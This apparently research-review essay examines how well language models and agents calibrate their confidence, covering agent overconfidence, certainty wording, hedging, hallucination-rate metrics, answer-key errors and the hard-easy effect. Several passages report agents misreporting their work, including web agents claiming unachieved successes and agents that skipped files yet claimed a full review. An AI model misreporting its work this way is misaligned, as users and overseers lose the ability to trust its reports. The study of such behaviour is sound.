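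All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three later models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a fix changes 107 lines of code on average. The forecasts came from an agent built on the same model as the one doing the work. Before the work, the forecasting agent could read the problem and the code but couldn't run anything. During the work, it saw the steps so far, and afterwards it reviewed the finished fix. In one version of the review, it had to look for bugs before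 giving a figure.

| When the forecast was made | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Afterwards, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Afterwards, bug hunt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

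In the paper's best-known result, Gemini 3 Pro agents had a 22% success rate but predicted 77% in the ordinary review. Their forecasts before starting the work were even further off.

Claude Opus 4.5 was underconfident by 10 points three-quarters of the way through these tasks, even though it failed most of them, so underconfidence also occurs on hard work. Between the first and last checkpoints, its confidence fell by 46 points on tasks it went on to complete and by 38 points on tasks it went on to fail, so the drop didn't help identify failures. The prompt for these checkpoints mentioned signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt about any unfinished work. When the same model reviewed the finished fixes, its average confidence was back up to 61%.

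Seeing the finished work didn't clearly help any of the models judge whether it had succeeded. Forecasts made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary reviews did, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64 compared with 0.51 to 0.58, but these differences could be due to chance, since Gemini had only 22 successes. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer. In one case, a one-line addition to a library catalogue's search failed after the ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, because another part of the program would still leave the new field out of the results.

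Bug hunting brought all three models' average confidence closer to their success rates. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by nearly the same amount on successful fixes (11 points) as on failed ones (12 points), so it barely got better at telling them apart. A similar drop on routine tasks could make its confidence less accurate. Gemini and Claude lowered their confidence more on failed fixes than on successful ones, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

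The ownership bias seen in chat models doesn't explain these results either. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini were both more confident in GPT's fixes. GPT's average confidence was 74% for its own fixes and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 91% for GPT's fixes and 72% for its own.

Overconfidence also appears outside software repair. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate at every point on the calibration curves for all five benchmarks, which include online shopping. Its expected calibration error ranged from 24 to 66 points, which is therefore also how far its average confidence exceeded its success rate. *StressWeb* (2026) reports that web agents claimed more successes than they achieved even under normal conditions, and up to 5.3 times as many as they achieved when the researchers altered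 the websites' behaviour.

Training can partly correct an agent's miscalibration. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent when its confidence at each step matched the eventual outcome. This cut its calibration error from 42 points to under 12 in ALFWorld, a simulated household. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it had more trouble telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

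### The scores agents give their own programs

In preliminary experiments reported in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), one model usually underrated its own work. The paper mainly studies whether agents can judge how long they take, but these experiments examined how well they judge quality. The agents had to recreate a program from its compiled version and documentation, without internet access or the original source code. They then scored their work from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared this with the share of hidden tests the new program passed.

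Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their programs by 20 points on average, and the scores they gave were only weakly related to how well each program worked. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its programs, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s to programs that passed fewer than half the tests.

Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. It gave a score of 86 to two programs that passed 99.5% and 96.7% of the tests. It was more cautious than GPT-5.6 Sol and also more successful, with an overall accuracy of 96.8% on these tasks compared with 82.0%. But Opus 5 could still miss a severe failure. When asked to recreate the programming language PHP, both agents gave themselves about 70, but their programs passed only 7% and 14.5% of the tests.

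These self-scores aren't probabilities of success, because the agents were asked only "How well did you do?" An agent could reasonably give 86 to a program that passes nearly every test, even though the benchmark counts a program as solved only if it passes all of them. The two older models were instead asked for a score based on their "own sense of effort", so the change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 may be partly due to the different prompt.

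### Tasks that are routine for people

Fixing a reported fault and setting up a server are ordinary work for a software engineer, but the repairs that Kaddour and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro were hard for that model, which completed only 22% of them. The results therefore don't show that agents are overconfident on tasks that are easy for them, and they don't contradict the underconfidence found on exam questions that models nearly always got right.

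How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how easy it is for an agent. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on computer work and estimates how long each task would take a person. Among tasks of under 30 minutes, only 11.1% were easy for agents, meaning that five models averaged more than 0.7 out of 1 for partial completion, and 44.4% were hard, with average scores below 0.3. Even a score of 0.7 is far from nearly certain success. The percentages would fit a group of only nine tasks, so they are rough.

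Researchers' labels can overstate or understate how difficult a task is for a model. In *Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (2026), capable models succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on a network task labelled "hard", while Llama 3.1 succeeded only 10% and 33% of the time on two "easy" comparison tasks.

Language models can often fail at tasks that need no special skill. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which 12 models had to review a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent didn't read every file. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent gave a misleading final response, either claiming a full review or not mentioning that some files were unread.

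A task can also be routine for one model and impossible for another even when both forecast the same chance of success. On one Terminal-Bench task, involving a connection that checks a user's login token, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Suvarna and colleagues chose this single example as an illustration, but it suggests that a model's forecast can depend more on how the task sounds than on the model's ability.

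### Tasks that agents complete more than 90% of the time

Few tasks on some agent benchmarks meet a strict standard of reliability. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) reports running five models five times on each of 381 web tasks. All 25 runs succeeded on only 14 tasks, and all 25 failed on 158. Any one model would have a longer list of routine tasks, because a single failure by another model disqualified a task here. The list should also grow as models improve. Suvarna and colleagues note that the best systems on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard now complete 87.4% of its tasks.

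There are very few measurements of models' confidence on routine practical tasks. Barkan et al., Kaddour et al. and Suvarna et al. all report the signed gap between predicted and actual success for whole benchmarks or mixtures of tasks, and none reports it separately for tasks with a success rate above 90%. Apart from Opus 5's ratings of its own programs, the closest measurement comes from a single task, on which GLM-5.2 forecast a 96% success rate and succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts (91%). With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from about 75% to 98%, so the model could have been either overconfident or underconfident.

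The 271 coding problems that every model solved in Barkan and colleagues' study aren't a fair test either, because the researchers selected them based on the models' results. A fair test would need new attempts at the same problems.

Suvarna and colleagues may already have the data for such a test, since they recorded forecasts and repeated attempts for every task. They could use half of the attempts to identify the tasks each model nearly always completes, then compare the model's forecasts for those tasks with its success rate in the other half.

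## How often claims of certainty are wrong

A language model can claim certainty by stating 100% confidence, by using a word such as "definitely", or by making a statement without a hedge. Researchers find and score these claims in different ways, so an error rate for one form can't be assumed to hold for the others.

### Stating 100%, saying "definitely" and leaving out the hedge

A stated confidence of 100% is the easiest to score. A program finds every answer with that figure and counts the wrong ones. The share of wrong answers equals the model's overconfidence, because a model can't be underconfident at 100%.

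Certainty expressed in words takes more work to check. A researcher can search for phrases such as "definitely" and "without doubt", but a search for "certain" would also find "I'm not certain", so a person or a second model may have to read each answer. To judge whether too many of the answers are wrong, the researcher also has to assign a probability to each phrase.

A plain assertion is the hardest to turn into a probability because it says nothing about how confident the speaker is. A speaker who is 70% sure and one who is 99.9% sure can both say "Canberra is the capital of Australia". Researchers identify plain assertions by the absence of a hedge, so the number they find depends on which words they treat as hedges.

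A count of certainty claims that left out plain assertions would miss much of the certainty that models express. Mazzaccara and colleagues also gave Qwen3-4B 150 stories in which the evidence settled the question. The model answered all of them correctly in plain sentences, without verbs such as "must" or "should", so a search for those verbs would have found no certainty claims.

### People who were completely sure

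In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked participants general-knowledge questions and had them give the probability that each answer was right. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, when participants were absolutely sure of an answer, they were right only 70% to 85% of the time.

The participants might have misunderstood probabilities, so a second experiment asked for odds. People chose the more common of two causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, and gave the odds that they were right. Odds make it easier to distinguish high levels of confidence that look similar as percentages, since 100 to 1 is about 99% and 1,000 to 1 is about 99.9%. The participants were still overconfident.

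Part of the error rate probably comes from the choice of questions. The textbook's example is whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, which people get wrong because they confuse it with amethyst. A test with many tempting wrong answers will produce more false certainty than everyday questions do.

### Accuracy at full confidence in language models

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models and people the same kind of test. A program combined facts from Wikidata, a public database, into 10,000 yes-or-no questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Five models answered them and stated their confidence. People recruited online answered ten questions each from a subset of 2,000.

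For each model, the researchers coded right answers as 1 and wrong ones as 0, then fitted a straight line:

predicted accuracy = a + b × (confidence − 1)

When confidence is 100%, the second term is zero, so a is the predicted accuracy. The slope, b, is how quickly accuracy falls as confidence falls. A calibrated model would have a = 1 and b = 1.

| Who answered | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Accuracy at 100% confidence | Slope |
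|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 43% | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 80% | 2.57 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 86% | 2.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 83% | 1.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 65% | 0.67 |
| People | 66% | 70% | 81% | about 0.5 |

The three most accurate models were therefore wrong on an estimated 14% to 20% of answers at full confidence, close to the 19% for people. Models and people differed more at lower confidence. For GPT-4o, the line predicts 54% accuracy at 90% confidence, so its overconfidence grows from 20 points at full confidence to 36 points. People became less overconfident as they became less sure, and were slightly underconfident when they put their chance of being right at 50%.

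The models' figures at 100% confidence are predictions from a line fitted to all their answers, so answers at 85% and 95% affect them too. GPT-4o's line can't hold across the whole scale, because it predicts only 3% accuracy at 70% confidence, and reversing the model's answers there would then give 97% accuracy. The line may still be accurate near the top of the scale, where most of the answers lie. GPT-3.5's overall score is also odd, since guessing on yes-or-no questions should give about 50%. A habit of favouring one answer, or mistakes in the automatically generated answer key, could have contributed.

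These models are now old. Results from 2026 mostly cover answers above a confidence cut-off such as 80% or 90%, not those at exactly 100%. The most direct is the earlier result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was wrong on 17% of the answers it gave with 90% to 100% confidence.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a model that runs on the user's own device. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8% on two sets of factual questions. Of all its factual answers, 67.9% were both wrong and given with at least 80% confidence, so at least 67.9% of its high-confidence answers were wrong. The AUROC was 0.471, slightly below chance, so its stated confidence did not help identify the mistakes.

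A model can give few confidently wrong answers overall and still be wrong in a large share of the answers it gives with high confidence. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), models guessed who had written a text. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of its answers, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 5.1%. But DeepSeek was right only about 5% of the time overall, so even if it gave every right answer with high confidence, about half of its high-confidence answers were wrong. Fable 5.2's figure may be low partly because the model seldom claimed high confidence on this task, as the Claude models in the test were underconfident.

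### What models mean by "certain"

Models give the expected answer when asked what "certain" means. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability, from 0 to 100, each of 11 expressions conveys, asking ten times per expression. The answers for "certain" were close to 100, with almost no variation between models. The answers for "possible" varied most and averaged about 51, compared with 37 for people.

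The models rated each word on its own, without a question to answer. A model that rates "certain" as 100% may still use the word for answers that are sometimes wrong.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, prompted GPT-4o to express uncertainty in words while it answered science questions from SciQ. They then used a program to find the value for each phrase that best predicted which answers were right, and compared these values with ratings people had given the same phrases in earlier studies.

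| Phrase | Value fitted for GPT-4o | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| sure | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

The fitted values are not accuracy rates. A value of zero for "likely" would mean that GPT-4o was always wrong when it used the word, which is hard to believe on a quiz where it usually gets more than 90% right. The lowest phrase is at exactly 0 and the highest at exactly 1, which suggests that the values were stretched to fill the scale. The program also pulled phrases with similar spelling towards similar values. The order of the phrases is therefore better evidence than the distances between them. "Absolutely certain" came first, as it should, but "almost certain" came below "I think".

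On average, people take "absolutely certain" to mean a 92% probability and "definite" to mean 99%. A model that is wrong on 8% of the answers it labels "absolutely certain" therefore matches what the average reader expects from the phrase. If it gave 100% as its confidence in those same answers, it would be overconfident by 8 percentage points.

### Answers without a hedge

Most people never ask a model for a confidence figure, so the wording of its ordinary answers matters more to them. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions. They asked each model every question twice, once in full and once without a key detail. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models gave 1,169 answers, and in the other 251 cases they almost always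 asked for clarification or declined.

The preregistered study's main result is that 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge, but 88.9% of the right answers carried no hedge either. The first figure is a poor measure of risk because it covers only wrong answers, and a user needs to know how often an answer without a hedge is wrong. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

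| Wording | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 72 | 128 | 64.0% |
| No hedge | 579 | 390 | 40.2% |
| All answers | 651 | 518 | 44.3% |

Answers without a hedge were wrong 40.2% of the time, compared with 44.3% for all answers. The error rate for hedged answers was almost 20 points above the overall rate, but the models hedged only 200 answers. The wording of an answer predicted whether it was right with an AUROC of 0.56, not much better than chance.

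The "no hedge" group includes some answers that left room for error. Two raters sorted answers into three levels: "hedged" for wording such as "I think" and "might", "qualified" for plain statements but also "likely" and "generally", and "assertive" for words such as "definitely". The 40.2% figure combines the qualified and assertive answers. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers, about 11, were assertive, which is too few to show how often answers that say "definitely" are wrong.

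Judging wording is also difficult. The raters' agreement on this part of the task was initially 0.498, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. After they reread the definitions and rated it again, they agreed perfectly.

The error rate depends heavily on the questions. The reported figures imply that about 35% of unhedged answers were wrong for the complete versions of the questions, and nearly half for the incomplete versions. Many questions were also difficult or deliberately misleading. The models had little or no chance to reason before answering, and the prompt asked them to be concise, which may have discouraged hedging. These figures don't measure how reliable an unhedged statement is on routine work.

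The incomplete questions show that models can present a guess as an ordinary answer. Only 27 of 471 such answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing detail. Wrong answers contained a hedge 27.3% of the time on the incomplete questions and 22.3% on the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, treated the absence of a hedge as a marker in its own right. They tested 13 models on 11 datasets in these steps:

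1. The model answers a question in ordinary sentences.
2. The researchers sample more answers to the same question.
3. A second model checks how many of the new answers contradict each original sentence. If two in ten do, confidence in that sentence is 80%.
4. The researchers average these figures over all the sentences that use the same phrase, or no hedge at all.

A model's average confidence when using a given phrase was fairly stable within a dataset but shifted between datasets. When Liu and Cohan used a phrase's average from one dataset to predict the model's confidence on another, the typical error was 12 to 29 points, compared with 8 to 16 within a single dataset. "Probably" may therefore express a different level of confidence in an answer about medicine than in one about football.

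The order of the phrases was more consistent across datasets, largely because of the unhedged sentences. Without those sentences, the correlation between the orders on different datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So whether a model hedges may be more informative than which hedge it picks. But the prompt had told the models to use such phrases when uncertain, so the lack of a hedge may mean less in an ordinary chat. The confidence figures also measure agreement among the model's own answers, which can all be wrong in the same way.

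### How rewriting turns "may" into "is"

When a model summarises or simplifies what someone else has written, it can drop a hedge and turn a possibility into a plain assertion. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a chest X-ray report. The report listed a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease.

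In one test, five models paraphrased 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. They also rewrote the scientific sentences as newspaper copy and the radiology sentences in simple language for patients. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, to reduce any preference for the text it saw first. Judgements of certainty are subjective, but the model's agreed with the average human judgement better than a typical person's did.

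Depending on the model, 30% to 49% of the new versions expressed a different level of certainty from the original. The figure reached 75% when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rewrote findings as news. Most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. But GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered the certainty of scientific findings about equally often, and Llama 3.3 70B lowered the certainty of radiology sentences more often than it raised it.

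Claude Haiku 4.5 had increased the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model, still changed the certainty in 56% of its news versions. Instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty reduced the changes, but about 40% of scientific sentences still changed in certainty. The last instruction made increases and decreases roughly equal in number.

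Belem and colleagues also asked whether models strengthen the claims they believe, and found no meaningful relationship between a model's own view of a scientific claim and how it changed the wording. An "is" in a summary is therefore poor evidence that the model is sure. A reader who sees only the summary still reads it as a claim of certainty, but a test of question answering would not count it.

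### Abstention and the hallucination rate

A model can avoid a false certainty claim by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all responses that are not correct

The denominator includes abstentions but leaves out right answers. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one, not what share of its answers are wrong.

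In the example of the thousand routine tasks, the model got 953 right and 47 wrong and never abstained. Its hallucination rate would be 100%, although only 4.7% of its answers were wrong. A model that got 200 of 1,000 questions right, got 200 wrong and abstained on 600 would have a hallucination rate of 25%, but half of its answers would be wrong.

The results from Sadi and colleagues show the same thing with real models. The rates below are calculated from their figures and count requests for clarification as abstentions.

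| Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 425 | 273 | 12 | 39.1% | 96% |
| Incomplete | 226 | 245 | 239 | 52.0% | 51% |

Removing the key detail made the answers less reliable but nearly halved the hallucination rate, because the models asked for clarification about a third of the time. Asking was the best response to an incomplete question, so the lower rate reflects a real improvement in behaviour. But the lower rate would still mislead someone who wanted to know whether to trust an answer.

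The hallucination rate also does not measure how certain a wrong answer sounds. "It's probably 1912" and "It's definitely 1912" count as equal errors if the correct year is 1913. A model could halve its false claims of certainty by adding accurate hedges without changing its hallucination rate. To measure claims of certainty, a test would have to record the wording or stated confidence of each answer as well as whether the model abstained.

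### Mistakes in the answer key

All these error rates depend on the researchers having the right answers. Suppose 2% of the answers in a key are wrong, and a model that is always right states 100% confidence every time. It will appear to be right 98% of the time and overconfident by 2 points.

Mistakes in the answer key distort the measured error rate more as models improve. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims at 100% confidence and is right on 990 of them. A key with 2% mistakes would mark about 20 of the right answers as wrong, along with the 10 real errors. About two-thirds of the claims marked wrong would then be true.

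This objection matters less when the error rate is higher. In the example of the thousand routine tasks, 4% of the certainty claims were wrong, and an answer key with mistakes in 2% of its answers could explain half of those errors. The same key would explain only a small part of the error rates of 14% to 20% that Sun and colleagues estimated for their three best models.

Mistakes in real answer keys and scoring programs make confident right answers look like overconfidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes an answer key that credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, while the model correctly gave eight. The scoring program also rejected right answers because they were worded differently from the key, such as "Hazell" instead of "James Hazell". Correcting these cases raised measured accuracy by four points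 for a DeepSeek model and three for Claude Sonnet.

Flawed questions and labels can inflate measured error rates. Fourteen of the 142 questions that Sadi and colleagues used referred to answer options that the models never saw. Leaving these out lowered the error rate on complete questions from 39.1% to 34.1%. The raters had also marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the researchers had to change 247 labels. Both raters had made this mistake on the same 19 replies in the sample they both scored, so agreement between raters doesn't prove that their labels are right.

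Long texts may have no complete answer key. In a separate check of biographies, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* reports that the evidence supported 83 of 100 claims, contradicted five and was insufficient to judge the other 12. The error rate could therefore be from 5% to 17%. One of the five contradicted claims had a confidence of at least 90%.

An independent check of the answer key would address this objection. Experts would review every answer marked wrong at 100% confidence, without knowing which answer came from the model and which from the key. They would also review a random sample of those marked right, because a faulty key can also mark wrong answers right. Checking only the answers marked wrong can never lower the model's score. If some claims of certainty are still wrong after both checks, errors in the key can't explain them, though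 a small sample would leave the exact rate uncertain.

### "Certain" in the sense of "sure enough to act"

Someone who says "I'm certain the meeting is at three" usually means there is no need to check. The speaker might agree that there is a 1% chance of being wrong and still consider the sentence true. If a model uses "certain" to mean "at least 95% likely", up to 5% of the answers it calls certain could be wrong without it misusing the word.

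This is a reasonable defence of certainty words, and the human rating of 92% for "absolutely certain" supports it. It is even stronger for plain assertions, since conversation would be tiresome if people hedged everything they could conceivably be wrong about. It is weaker for a stated 100%, which prompts often define as total certainty, and the models that Petridis and colleagues tested rated the word "certain" itself at almost exactly 100.

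The error rate can also show the limits of this defence. If a model called an answer certain only when it had at least a 95% chance of being right, about 95% or more of those answers would be right over a large sample. GPT-4o's predicted accuracy at full confidence is 80%, so its threshold for certainty would be 80% or lower. Few people would call that sure enough to act on when a mistake has serious consequences.

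Researchers could test whether a model uses "certain" to mean "sure enough to act" by changing the penalty for wrong answers. They could ask it the same questions twice under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a penalty that makes answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence the first time and only above 99% the second. If the model uses the word that way, it should say "certain" less often under the higher penalty, and fewer of its certain answers should be wrong. If neither changes, the model's use of the word doesn't depend on a threshold for action.

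Existing experiments with bets only partly answer whether claims of certainty are meant literally. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were willing to stake money on their confidence judgements, so they meant it when they said they were certain. Barkan and colleagues offered models coding contracts with a threshold of only 50%, which is far too low to test what a model means by 100%.

In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues had people answer a question, see a model's answer and then revise their own. Seeing the model's answer raised people's confidence more than their accuracy, adding 4.2 points to their overconfidence. When they also saw the model's stated confidence, the increase in overconfidence was 7.6 points, with no significant further gain in accuracy.

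## Why the two errors can point in opposite directions

A model with no overall bias can still understate its reliability on routine tasks and overstate it when it claims certainty. Random variation in its confidence figures, combined with the limits at the top and bottom of the confidence scale, can produce both errors. The cause matters when correcting the figures, because averaging reduces random variation but does not remove bias.

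### The limits of the scale

The signed gap for a group of answers is its mean confidence minus its accuracy, a. Mean confidence can be anything from 0 to 1, so the gap must lie between −a and 1 − a. At 100% confidence the gap is 1 − a, which can't be negative, so any calibration error is overconfidence. On routine tasks accuracy is close to 1, so confidence can't exceed it by much, and any large calibration error is underconfidence.

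These limits determine the direction of any error, but a model could still avoid both errors. It could state 97% confidence on tasks it gets right 97% of the time and keep 100% for answers that are never wrong.

Random variation alone can make the two errors point in opposite directions. Suppose a model correctly estimates that it has a 98% chance of success on some kind of task, but random error moves its stated confidence up or down by 6 points, equally often. The low figure is 92%, and the high one would be 104% but is capped at 100%. The model's mean stated confidence is therefore 96%, so it is underconfident by 2 points on these tasks overall. But when it claims 100% certainty, it succeeds 98% of the time, so those claims are overconfident by 2 points.

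Juslin and colleagues call this a scale-end effect and estimated its size in people. They fitted a model to almost 40,000 answers to two-option questions, where confidence runs from 50% (a guess) to 100%. In the model, a person's inner judgement is correct, and their stated confidence is that judgement plus random error. The best fit had an error variance of 0.02, or a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. That much error would make people overconfident by 6 points on questions where they can only guess, and underconfident by 6 points on questions they always get right.

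### Two kinds of task and no overall bias

The ends of the scale are only part of the explanation. Suppose a model does 2,000 tasks. Half are easy, with a 95% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 65% chance. The model states 100% confidence on seven in ten easy tasks and three in ten hard ones, and 60% confidence on the rest. Among tasks of the same difficulty, its stated confidence is unrelated to whether it succeeds.

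| | States 100% | States 60% | All answers | Mean confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy kind | 665 of 700 right | 285 of 300 right | 95% right | 88% | −7 points |
| Hard kind | 195 of 300 right | 455 of 700 right | 65% right | 72% | +7 points |
| Both kinds | 86% right | 74% right | 80% right | 80% | 0 |
| Signed gap, both kinds | +14 points | −14 points | 0 | | |

The 2,000 answers show the hard-easy effect when a researcher groups them by task. If the researcher groups the same answers by stated confidence instead, the results show that 14% of the certainty claims are wrong and that the model's accuracy is well above 60% when it states 60%. Both findings are correct, and the model's overall confidence equals its overall accuracy.

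This is regression to the mean. When two quantities are only loosely related, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. The model is unusually likely to succeed at the easy tasks, and its confidence in them is high, but not as high as it should be. When the model claims certainty, its confidence is unusually high, and its accuracy is also above average, but by less than the confidence implies.

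Two slopes make this precise. Going from the hard kind to the easy kind, the chance of success rises by 30 points and mean confidence by 16, a slope of 0.53. Going from 60% to 100% confidence, accuracy rises by 12 points out of 40, a slope of 0.30. Perfect calibration would require a slope of 1 in each case. For straight-line relationships like these,

slope by task × slope by statement = r²

where r is the correlation between stated confidence and the chance of success. Here r is 0.4 and the product is 0.16. Both slopes can equal 1 only if r is 1, so a model whose confidence follows its chance of success imperfectly must fail at least one of the two tests.

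Changing the model's stated confidence only shifts the error from one place to another. The table gives the signed gaps, in percentage points, for four versions of the model, each with a mean confidence of 80%.

| Version | Easy kind | Hard kind | Higher figure | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% or 60%, as above | −7 | +7 | +14 | −14 |
| 86% instead of 100%, 74% instead of 60% | −13 | +13 | 0 | 0 |
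| 80% every time | −15 | +15 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% on 7 in 8 easy tasks and 1 in 8 hard ones, otherwise 60% | 0 | 0 | +9 | −9 |

In the second row, a developer has replaced each confidence figure with the actual accuracy of the answers given that figure. Every statement is now calibrated, but the hard-easy effect has nearly doubled. The correction is still worth making because it improves the Brier score from 0.176 to 0.156, although it can't tell the model which tasks are hard.

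The earlier model that always states 80% is the extreme case, calibrated by statement but off by 15 points on each kind of task.

In the last row, by contrast, the model's figures are noisy but average exactly 95% on the easy kind and 65% on the hard kind. A study that grouped by task would therefore find no problem, even though about 9% of the model's certainty claims would be wrong.

### Starting from the chance or from the forecast

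Erev, Wallsten and Budescu analysed the same human data in two ways. They found underconfidence when they started from the true chance and overconfidence when they started from the stated probability. They also built a model that produces both at once, assuming only that a person has a true judgement and that random error alters the figure the person gives.

An invented forecaster shows how this works. Half the events have a 90% chance of happening and half have a 10% chance. The forecaster knows which are which, but one time in eight states the wrong one of the two figures. The likely events then receive an average forecast of

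7/8 × 90% + 1/8 × 10% = 80%

Events with a true chance of 90% get an average forecast of 80%, and events that the forecaster puts at 90% happen 7/8 × 90% + 1/8 × 10% = 80% of the time. A researcher who groups events by their true chance therefore concludes that the forecaster is too timid, while one who groups them by forecast concludes that the forecaster is too bold.

In this literature, "underconfident" often means too close to the middle of the scale. By that definition, a forecast of 20% for an event with a 10% chance is underconfident, although its signed gap is positive. The definition agrees with the sign of the gap when the chance of success is above 50%, as it is throughout the two-kinds example.

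Budescu and Johnson (2011), in *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments*, state both requirements. The first is that P(event | confidence = c) = c. The second is that the average confidence in events with probability p is p. Researchers rarely test the second outside the laboratory because they seldom know the true probability of a single event. Budescu and Johnson estimate it with a statistical model, which they applied to data from people who stated their confidence before throwing a basketball.

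In one experiment, 45 people threw three times from each of 12 spots. Among throws with the same stated confidence, those from farther away went in less often, so overconfidence grew with distance. Budescu and Johnson estimated that an extra 100 inches roughly halved the odds of success. But when they started from each throw's estimated chance of success instead of the stated confidence, the pattern reversed for throws from the side of the court, and people overestimated their chances less as distance grew.

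In another experiment, 42 people threw five times from each of seven distances. Once the analysis controlled for distance and thrower, stated confidence had no detectable relationship with success. The calibration curve for all distances combined was steeper than the curves for single distances. A curve for mixed tasks can therefore slope upwards only because confidence is higher for easier kinds of task, even if confidence does not distinguish good attempts from bad ones within each kind. The model in the two-kinds example has this weakness.

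### The hard-easy effect in people

In *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* (1977), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described the hard-easy effect in detail. They asked people general-knowledge questions with two options. People were overconfident on sets they got right less than about 75% of the time, and underconfident on easier sets.

The crossing point is suspicious, because 75% is the middle of a scale that runs from 50% to 100%. Someone who picked confidence ratings evenly from that scale without reading the questions would average 75% on every set. They would look overconfident on sets with accuracy below 75% and underconfident on sets above it. Juslin and colleagues argue that noise and measurement problems would put the crossing near 75% even if people's judgements had no bias.

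One of these problems arises even when confidence has no noise. A researcher who judges difficulty by the share of right answers, then subtracts that share from confidence, uses the same number twice. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on every question and always states 80%. By chance, it gets 22 of 25 questions right on one set (88%) and 18 of 25 on another (72%). The model then looks underconfident by 8 points on the set that looks easy and overconfident by 8 points on the one that looks hard. Juslin and colleagues call this linear dependency. They removed it with a method from Klayman and others, which uses half the questions to measure difficulty and the other half to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy.

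They tried the corrections on 17 of their own data sets. Without any correction, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. Allowing for scale-end effects alone reduced this to 4.1 points, and splitting the questions alone reduced it to 4.2. Both corrections together reduced it to 2.0 points, which left overconfidence of about 3 points at 50% accuracy and underconfidence of about 6 points at 100%.

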